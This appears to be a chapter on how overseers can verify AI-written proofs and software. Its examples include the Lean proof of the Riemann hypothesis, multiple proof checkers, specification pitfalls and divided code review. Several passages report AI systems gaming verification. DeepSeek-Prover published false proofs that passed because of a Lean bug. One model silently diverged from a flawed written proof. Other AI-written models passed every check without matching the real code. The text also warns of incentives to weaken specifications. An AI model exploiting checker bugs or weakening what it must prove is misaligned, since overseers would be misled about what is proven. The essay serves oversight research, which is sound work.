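| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at *s*, |
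| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and *s* is not a negative even number, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the fourth piece. The zeta function has no value at 1, where it grows without limit. But a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the construction in Mathlib produces an arbitrary one, about −0.977. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe that construction in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis did not exclude 1. If the arbitrary value had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out this danger, so experts had already argued over the statement before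 anyone had a proof of it.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the answers to the other questions in a public log. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Dozens of other people also compiled the library.

A file can compile while proving something other than what its title suggests. For example, it could redefine a familiar name so that an impressive theorem becomes trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a *challenge file*, which imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems with `sorry` in place of each proof. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, compared those statements with the theorems in Alpöge's library, and they matched. Tampering with Mathlib could also have changed what the theorems meant, so Sutherland confirmed that the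 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

The last question was whether the proof was valid. Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious file could interfere with the check. The volunteers therefore converted the library into an *export*, a 61.6-gigabyte file that lists the proof's explicit steps and contains no code to run. Several checkers then processed the export or the compiled modules. The table shows Sutherland's results as of 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

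| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanchecker (Lean's own kernel) | Each module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda (an independent kernel in Rust) | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche (a formally verified checker) | Full export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean (another independent kernel) | Each module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
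| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | Full export | No verdict yet | Still running on one thread each |

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, stopped without a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", which is neither an acceptance nor a rejection. Someone summarising such a log carelessly could count a declined check as one that found no errors.

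In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (21 November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof and listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Maier wrote that, as of the morning of 22 November, the kernel had not finished its runs on the full export. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since the kernel had already accepted every module separately and other checkers had accepted the whole export. Still, an overseer can resolve such a discrepancy only with a log of which program checked which file and when it finished.

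### Why one checker was not enough

Before 2026, few people had found bugs that would make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models then became very good at finding bugs, and reports of faults in the kernel and other checkers briefly rose sharply. Some people also worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit such a bug than to write a real proof. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to build more checkers, and a public collection now has 36.

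Independent checkers protect against a programming mistake in any one of them, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. They protect less against a flaw in Lean's logic itself, since every checker that implemented the logic faithfully would share it. That would be a *correlated failure*, in which two checks miss the same problem for the same reason. Breitner wrote con-leche to deal with both risks. It comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. This guarantee still depends on set theory being consistent and on the compiler and hardware working properly, but these are far less doubtful than a new and complicated program.

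Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to, but AI systems have benefited from such bugs. In December 2025, Rute (2025) warned in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that the Lean community had no clear notion of what counts as correct when the author may be adversarial. In the discussion that followed, Niels Voss listed earlier exploits. In one, some of DeepSeek-Prover V2's published proofs were false because a bug in an old version of Lean had silently let a failed proof search pass as a finished proof. The model need not have intended this. If training rewards whatever Lean accepts, it also rewards proofs that Lean accepts by mistake.

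A list of axioms would have revealed the DeepSeek problem, and it also reveals a bug that security researchers reported in September 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how they found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. When a program asked for one byte of text at a very distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` feature lets proofs rely on the results of compiled code. The researchers used it to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Since anything follows from a contradiction, they then "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

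The kernel was not at fault, because `native_decide` adds an axiom that places the compiler in the trusted base. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's library uses. But Sutherland's log shows that the five headline theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, so an overseer can confirm from a single line of output that the proof could not have exploited the bug.

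### What a person still has to read

Artificial Wasteland counts 19 lines of statements for the five theorems, or 24 with the list of axioms. No program can confirm that these lines mean what mathematicians think they mean. The site examines them by removing or loosening one clause at a time to find what that clause excludes. Two of the three statements about Dirichlet L-functions apply only to points whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Including points with real part 0 would make both statements false, because some of these functions have genuine zeros there.

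That mistake would have been fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would have drawn attention to the wording. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may be much easier to prove than the intended one and gives no sign of trouble. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark of AI translation into Lean. The benchmark's designers gave a model a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is impossible and anything follows from it. Lean would correctly accept a proof of the translated statement.

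The Riemann statement also relies on a great deal of earlier work to stay short. A name such as `riemannZeta` depends on other definitions, which depend on still others, and the exported challenge file contains 51,692 declarations. Readers can treat the statement as five short clauses only because they trust the people who built and reviewed Mathlib.

Identical formal statements can differ in meaning if the definitions they rely on differ. A few days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic published a much shorter proof whose file of statements was byte-for-byte identical to Alpöge's, but it uses a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland compared the two and found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones were not, and nobody had formally checked that they are equivalent. A real difference seems very unlikely here, but it would be a much more serious possibility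 in a private codebase whose definitions change every week.

### Formal proofs and written arguments

When an AI system supplies both a written argument and a Lean proof, checking one does not check the other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model used the correct factorisation without mentioning the error and returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem, even though the written proof was wrong.

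Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much larger case. OpenAI had published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds *m* derivatives of a transformed function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the original. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. The Lean proof also uses a different bound on the effect of pressure and derives it by another method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof therefore does not show that the paper is right, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

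The reason is that the AI system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the written version. If the written argument contains an error, the process favours departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing can require answers that no algorithm can compute. This result concerns the worst case and implies little about typical papers. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies in just over three minutes once the researchers had told it which passage to examine. Finding every discrepancy in a long paper is harder, and the researchers describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

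This doesn't matter to an overseer who only needs to know that the final theorem is true, since they can ignore the paper. But an overseer who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives has to check the written argument in the usual way, because the Lean proof doesn't cover it. Alpöge's release avoids the problem because he published no written proof that could differ from the Lean code.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

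Without a written proof, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end when it appeared, Maier reports. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in September, when Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a 13-million-line Lean proof that Claude had written in 11 days. Mathematicians already understood that theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who held a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, compiled and checked Claude's version and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

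Formal checking can still help people understand what they are checking. A few years ago the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. A presentation from Lean (2026) notes that the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. They could experiment with the argument because Lean reported an error whenever a change broke something.

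In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) reports that volunteers first tried to shorten Alpöge's library by deleting whatever the final theorem did not use. This removed at most about 8% of the library, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, while the rest builds theory that Mathlib lacked. Sernau, some colleagues and Claude then rewrote the proof from scratch. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a longer edition of about 300,000 lines includes explanations and a reader's guide. The new version compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

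At 400 lines an hour, someone could read the compact edition in 190 hours, but would probably not understand it at that speed. More importantly, nobody had to compare the rewritten proof with the original 17 million lines, because Sutherland could build and check the new editions directly. If a software team had an equally good specification, it could let an AI system rewrite a confusing codebase more clearly, and could then check the result in the same way.

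### What a proof about software covers

The standard example of proven software is seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). Its verifiers proved that the code meets its specification for every input. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, verifying a million-line codebase would take about 2,300 person-years and 23 million lines of proof.

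AI has removed much of the work of writing proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody needs to read them, because the proof assistant Rocq checks them.

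The project avoided writing specifications from scratch by automatically converting existing *fuzz tests* into formal specifications for the compiled code, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test is a program that feeds a library huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Given these specifications, Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

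EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what the proofs guarantee. Suppose one of the 239 entry points is a test program that passes a file to an XML parser. The proof establishes that the compiled program exits normally for every file under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). This is a much stronger guarantee than any amount of fuzzing could give, because fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible files.

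The same proof leaves out a great deal:

- It does not show that the parser reads files correctly. A parser that threw every file away unread would satisfy the specification, unless the test program happened to check the output.
- It covers only the functions that this test program calls, in the way that it calls them. An application that calls them in another order gets no guarantee.
- It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few laptops or servers use. Another processor needs another compiled program and another proof.
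- It relies on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and the real ones may behave differently.

One great advantage of working on compiled code is that the compiler no longer has to be trusted. A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler translates that code wrongly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this reason for a similar project, which produced a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common but also harder to model.

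Faults outside the trusted base can still cause trouble. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. The proof covered the program but not the runtime.

An announcement can also suggest that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" in SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving cryptographically that a program ran correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system. An overseer should therefore ask for the theorem itself and a list of its assumptions.

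### Wrong and oversized specifications

When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents a theorem about a version of zlib that an AI system had converted to Lean. It states that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem is short, easy to understand and useful, but a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also does not require the compressed file to follow the published zlib format, so other programs might be unable to open it. The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, which makes such failures unlikely. Claude has separately proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard, which provides the kind of guarantee this theorem lacks, for that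 one implementation.

Other errors arise when an AI system writes a formal model of the code and then proves things about the model. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines in agreement, it produced essentially the textbook algorithm from the appendix of a well-known paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that AI cannot yet do it alone, but the figures come from other people's research. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model by fixed rules, or at least running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

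AI reviewers do not reliably catch errors in specifications. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written specifications for Rust programs left out assumptions, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. A system that gains from completing a proof also has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove, so someone other than the builder should write or approve the specification, preferably before the work begins.

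A full specification can also be too long to check reliably. A mathematician can state the Riemann hypothesis in a line because it is a single claim about objects that other people have already defined. Much of a commercial system consists of particular decisions, such as how long to keep deleted staff records, which customers get a discount and what happens when a payment fails halfway. No general principle implies these decisions, so a full specification has to list them. Even if the specification for the million-line codebase were only a tenth as long as the code, reading its 100,000 lines at 400 lines an hour would take 250 hours. A reader could miss a contradiction between two rules 60,000 lines apart as easily as the mismatch between cents and dollars.

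A specification can stay short by referring to something that already exists. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a program in Rocq and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. Nobody has to write a separate specification for each program, because the original program serves as one. Theorem argues that this should work for larger systems too, since many new features mostly preserve what the existing ones do. That is plausible for a team moving an old, trusted system to a new language, although any faults in the old system would carry over. It helps much less with a system that an AI has built from scratch, because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

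The alternative is to prove only the few properties that matter most and use other methods for the rest. For the million-line codebase, one such property could be that no customer can ever see another customer's data. Stating this formally requires decisions that the English sentence leaves open. If the system shows two competing customers the total of their sales, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Somebody has to decide whether this counts as seeing the other customer's data before a proof assistant can establish whether the code allows it.

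## Dividing the artefact into parts that can be checked separately

When a claim about a large system has no formal proof, overseers can use *decomposition*, which means dividing the artefact, or the question of whether it is acceptable, into parts that reviewers can check separately. (Debates between AI systems divide arguments in a similar way.) Approving every part does not rule out mismatches between them, such as one part using cents and another using dollars, so reviewers must also check what each part relies on the others to do.

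### When checking the parts is enough

Suppose a Catalogue module supplies prices to a Billing module, which charges customers. The overseer wants to establish *P*, that every customer pays the listed price. Billing can ensure *P* only if assumption *A* holds, that the numbers it receives are the listed prices in cents.

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a method for combining separate checks of such modules. Its basic statement is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. By the definition in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), this means that any system that contains module M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for two modules is:

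```
⟨A⟩     Billing                ⟨P⟩
⟨true⟩  Catalogue              ⟨A⟩
-----------------------------------
⟨true⟩  Billing ‖ Catalogue    ⟨P⟩
```

The lines above the bar are the two checks, and the line below is the conclusion. "True" means no assumption is necessary, and ‖ means the modules run together. One reviewer reads Billing and confirms that it charges the right amount if prices arrive in cents. Another reads Catalogue and confirms that it always sends the listed prices in cents. Neither has to read the other module. If Catalogue sends 20 for an item that costs $20, the second check fails, but a reviewer who did not know about A would probably see nothing wrong.

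The rule also applies to more than two modules, and *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends it to systems that behave partly at random. If each of the 2,000 modules in the million-line codebase makes ten assumptions about the others, reviewers compare 20,000 assumptions with guarantees instead of reading 1,999,000 pairs of modules.

Checking each module under assumptions about the others saves work only if those assumptions are short. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves, for a class of communicating programs, that whenever two modules together have a property, there is an assumption that lets the assume-guarantee rule establish it. But the assumption used in the proof is a complete description of the other module, so a reviewer who has to study it saves no work.

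Modules also often rely on each other in a circle. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two tiny processes. One repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, and the other copies *c* into *d*. Both variables start at 0. The first process keeps *c* at 0 as long as *d* stays at 0, and the second keeps *d* at 0 as long as *c* does. Both variables therefore stay at 0 forever, even though each guarantee depends on the other. For either to change, one process would have to break its guarantee first, while its own assumption still held, and neither process does that.

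The same reasoning fails if "stays at 0" becomes "eventually becomes 1". Each process still keeps its guarantee, since *c* will become 1 if *d* does and *d* will become 1 if *c* does, but neither variable ever changes. A shop's software could fail in the same way if Billing charges the customer only after Warehouse confirms that the goods have left, and Warehouse sends the goods only after Billing confirms payment. No order is ever completed, even though both modules do what their interfaces specify.

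Circular support is therefore easiest to justify for guarantees that something bad never happens. If the guarantees are that something good eventually happens, at least one of them normally has to be established without relying on the others. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) describes circular rules whose proofs convert efficiently into non-circular ones, so it may be reasonable to ask a builder for a non-circular argument.

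Lamport, one of the inventors of these rules, later doubted that they were much use. In *Composition* (1998), he argued that dividing a proof among a system's components usually makes it longer, because somebody has to invent and check the assumptions and then still carry out all the steps of the undivided proof. He made exceptions for parts small enough for a computer to check by examining every possible behaviour, and for components that several systems will reuse.

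Lamport's objection concerns the total amount of work. But an overseer of a million lines is limited mainly by how much they can take in at once, and AI systems can now do much of the extra work of writing and checking assumptions. Dividing the artefact can therefore be worthwhile even if it adds to the total work, provided each part is manageable.

### What makes a system divisible

Whether short assumptions exist depends on the system's structure. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only weakly across subsystems. His example is an office building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, they even out within each room in hours, but across rooms in days. In the short run,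 each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the rooms affect each other only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

An interface is useful for the same reason as the single thermometer. A reviewer of Billing needs to know one fact about the numbers Catalogue sends, and can ignore how Catalogue works.

Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he loses only about five parts' work to an interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Checking an artefact in parts helps reviewers in a similar way. When an AI system changes one module,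 the overseer has to recheck only that module and the modules that rely on it.

The comparison with physical systems is limited, because a little heat leaking through a wall has a small effect, but one rarely used connection between two modules can delete a database. A codebase may look nearly decomposable on a diagram of which modules call each other and still have its worst flaw in one of the few connections.

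Simon mostly described systems that already exist. Parnas (1971), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how programmers should divide the software they design. He compared two designs for a small program that produces an alphabetical index. In the conventional design, each module carries out one step, such as reading the lines or sorting them. Every module then depends on how the program stores lines in memory, so changing the storage format means changing all of them. In the design Parnas preferred, each module hides a decision that is likely to change, and only one module depends on the storage format. This principle became known as *information hiding*.

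Information hiding can remove the problem of cents and dollars. One module defines what an amount of money is and provides operations such as adding two amounts or charging an amount to a card. Other modules cannot access the number inside, so they cannot treat it as the wrong unit. No interface then depends on Assumption A, and only one reviewer has to think about units.

### Four ways to divide a review

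Reviewers can divide the work along the boundaries that the builder chose, or they can follow flows, changes or particular claims about the system. Each choice makes some flaws easier to find and others harder.

| Divide by | What one reviewer reads | Flaws it exposes | Flaws it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | One module and its interface | Errors inside the module | Mismatches that the interfaces do not mention |
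| Flow | The modules that take part in one job | Mismatches along the path | Interference between jobs, and code that no listed job uses |
| Change | One addition or correction | New code that does not do its job | Old code that the change breaks, and harm that builds up over many changes |
| Property | Everything that could violate one claim | Violations anywhere in the system | Violations of claims that nobody listed |

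Dividing by module is the quickest way to cover everything, taking 2,500 hours for the million-line codebase, but it works badly for delocalised plans because each reviewer sees only one fragment of a purpose. Reading the 300 flows from the earlier example takes 4,500 hours and puts those fragments next to each other, but it can still miss interference between flows. For example, the flow that closes a customer's account and the flow that sends monthly bills may both be correct, yet produce a bill for a closed account if they run at the same moment.

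Reviewing by change suits software that grows gradually, because each change has a purpose that the reviewer can compare with the code. It is less suited to an artefact that an AI system delivers all at once. It also draws attention away from unchanged code. In the personnel database example, a programmer extended RESTORE to records from earlier sessions, which made a line wrong that the extension did not touch.

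Dividing by property can take much less work than the alternatives. Suppose the claim to check is that no customer can see another's data, and only 120 of the 2,000 modules are thought to handle customer data. Reading those takes 150 hours, but the check could miss a problem if another module also handles customer data and nobody knows. A sensible overseer might have a model read everything, module by module, and have people check only a few properties whose failure would be disastrous.

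### Evidence from experiments

There is little experimental evidence on whether dividing work helps reviewers. In one controlled experiment (di Biase et al., 2019, *The effects of change decomposition on code review*), 28 professional developers, doctoral students and master's students reviewed changes to a Java version of an arcade game, about 3,000 lines long. The changes covered about 100 lines in seven files. They added a new behaviour for one enemy and reorganised the code for all enemies. The researchers had planted three defects.

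Half the participants received the two changes in one pull request, and the other half received them as separate pull requests. All participants first learned the system by adding three small features to it, and the researchers balanced the groups for experience.

| Result | One combined change | Two separate changes | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
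| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | Not significant |

Splitting the changes did not help reviewers find more defects or finish significantly sooner, but it may have reduced false alarms. This is possibly because reviewers with separate changes more often looked up the surrounding code before commenting, as screen recordings showed. However, the researchers made at least seven comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. If those comparisons were independent, the probability of getting at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance would be about one in five.

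The experiment is also a weak test of whether dividing very large artefacts helps reviewers. A reviewer can easily handle a 100-line change whole, so splitting it could not make the review much easier. The result is more relevant to everyday pull requests, where it gives a modest reason to keep unrelated changes separate.

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested a reviewer with too little capacity to review the whole artefact at once. The reviewer was a small model, Gemma 4 e4b, and the artefact was a Python codebase of about 500 lines with 11 planted flaws. Winninger assumed that the model could reliably use no more than about 4,000 tokens, so the model reviewed one function at a time. In separate passes, it answered questions such as whether the function matched its description and whether it had any undeclared side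 effects.

The codebase had two versions, which behaved identically before the flaws were added. The constrained version declared precisely what data each function accepts and returns, used data structures that cannot be changed after creation, and had automatic tools that rejected code that broke the rules. It also separated functions that only calculate from those that affect the outside world. In some runs, the reviewer could also use a 200-line program that retrieves the description and interface of any module. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that a reviewer reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are real flaws.

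| Version of the code | Lookup program | Flaws found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unconstrained | No | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 100% |
| Unconstrained | Yes | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 100% |
| Constrained | No | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Constrained | Yes | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 95.7% |

Much of the improvement came from three flaws that each broke a rule for the whole program. The model found none of them when it had neither aid, two with the lookup program alone, and all three in the constrained code. We would expect this from assume-guarantee reasoning, because a reviewer who sees only one function can notice a broken rule only if the rule is also available to them.

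Winninger calls the study preliminary, and it used so few flaws that a single one changes recall by nine percentage points. The constrained version also differed from the other in many ways at once. It kept the program's rules beside the code they govern, while the other version kept them in a separate document, so better placement may explain some of the gain. In an earlier trial with a single prompt and eight flaws, the model found four with both aids and five with neither. How the model divided its review apparently mattered as much as how the code was written.

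### When small error rates add up

Dividing a review creates many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that each of the 2,000 module checks gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all 2,000 are right is 0.999^2,000, or about 13.5%. On average, two checks will be wrong. For a 90% chance that all are right, each check could be wrong only about once in 19,000 times.

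Repeating the checks can help a great deal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a system named MAKER and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models at the time failed to write out the whole solution for more than about six disks. Even a model that made one error in every 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 errors over the full puzzle.

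MAKER used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. It asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it had *k* more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the accepted answer is right with probability

```
        1
-----------------
1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k
```

The chance of getting every move right is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough, and MAKER then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

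Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance that all 2,000 module checks give the right result from 13.5% to 99.8%. This only roughly doubles the number of checks, because the first two votes nearly always agree. The required lead grows very slowly with the number of steps, so even very long tasks remain practical. But the computation MAKER needs rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because two long sequences of moves seldom match exactly.

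All this depends on the errors being independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) sets out the conditions mathematically. Majority voting on a yes-or-no question improves reliability if each vote is right more than half the time, and reduces it if each is right less than half the time. If the votes share a cause of error, more voting may not help. Suppose the 0.1% error rate exists because the model always misjudges one kind of module, and each module has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that kind. Every vote on such a module will be wrong, so the chance of getting all 2,000 modules right stays at 13.5% however many votes the overseer collects.

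Meyerson and colleagues found some signs of this even in their simple puzzle. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both, but in the full run a few moves had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

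A different kind of check may be more valuable than another vote. Aksu shows that if a check's errors are independent of what went wrong before, its approval multiplies the odds that the work is correct by a fixed factor. For a check that approves 95% of sound modules and 5% of flawed ones, that factor is 19. If a module was 90% likely to be sound (odds of 9 to 1), approval raises the odds to 171 to 1, or 99.4%. Asking the same model the same question again would add much less if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A review of the flow that the module belongs to might add more.

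The Towers of Hanoi suits division unusually well. Each call received the correct strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and needed nothing else. Every step was the same kind of task with a single right answer, so a program could compare votes exactly. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run.

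Software review has none of these advantages. Modules vary, and nobody knows beforehand which code from elsewhere in the system a reviewer will need. Two reviewers may describe the same flaw in different words or report different flaws in the same module. The error rate is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question which important problems can be divided this finely. They obtained promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using a version of MAKER that works out how to divide the task, but multiplication also has exact answers.

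### Flaws that belong to no part

Even perfect checks of every part can miss a flaw that exists only in the combination. Suppose an order must go through within one second and passes through 12 modules in turn, each guaranteed to respond within 100 milliseconds. Every module can meet its limit and the order can still take 1.2 seconds. The overseer could lower the limit to 80 milliseconds per module, for a total of 0.96 seconds, but this assumes that the order passes through each module only once. Programmers often make a module try again if the next one fails. If four modules in a chain each make up to three attempts, one customer click can send 81 requests (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) to a database that is already overloaded.

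Access rights can combine badly too. One module lets support staff correct a customer's email address. Another lets customers reset their passwords through an emailed link. Each module enforces its own rules correctly, but together they let a member of staff take over any account by changing its email address and then requesting a reset link. Neither module's interface includes the rule that only the customer can get into a customer's account.

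Information can leak through two reports that are each harmless alone. Suppose a company's payroll system must never reveal total pay for a group of fewer than five people. One module reports that the ten people in a department earn $500,000 in total. Another reports that the nine of them with more than a year's service earn $455,000. Each total is allowed, but anyone who sees both can subtract to find that the tenth person earns $45,000. To rule out such leaks, a reviewer has to consider every combination of reports that one person could see.

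Unstated assumptions cause a different kind of failure, because the division would have worked if somebody had written them down. Abadi and Lamport describe a program in which two processes run at the same time to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Process A subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and process B subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. Once the two numbers are equal, their shared value is the answer. In a more realistic version, process A first copies *b* into a private variable and then subtracts the copy from *a*. This is safe only because process B never changes *b* while *a* is larger.

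Now suppose an AI system speeds up process B by letting it replace *b* with *a* − *b* whenever that is smaller. This leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged, so a reviewer of process B would be right to call it valid mathematics. If *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, the correct answer is 1. Process A copies the 3, and process B then changes *b* to 2. Process A subtracts its outdated 3 from 5, which leaves *a* = 2. The numbers are now equal, so the program gives the answer 2. The flaw is easy to see once somebody states that *b* must not change while *a* is larger, but this condition is not written in either the old process A or the new process B.

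In other cases each part satisfies a complete and accurate description, but the parts are still wrong together. Lamport's example is a digital clock with separate hour and minute displays that do not change at exactly the same moment. Between 8:59 and 9:00 it briefly shows either 8:00 or 9:59. The minute display correctly goes from 59 to 0, and the hour display correctly goes up by one. But if a payroll system reads the clock at that moment, an employee's working time will be wrong by about an hour. Lamport's specification includes an extra variable that records when the clock is between times. A system that checks such a signal can wait for the change to finish, but reviewing either display alone would not reveal that the signal is needed.

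### Requiring builders to make the artefact divisible

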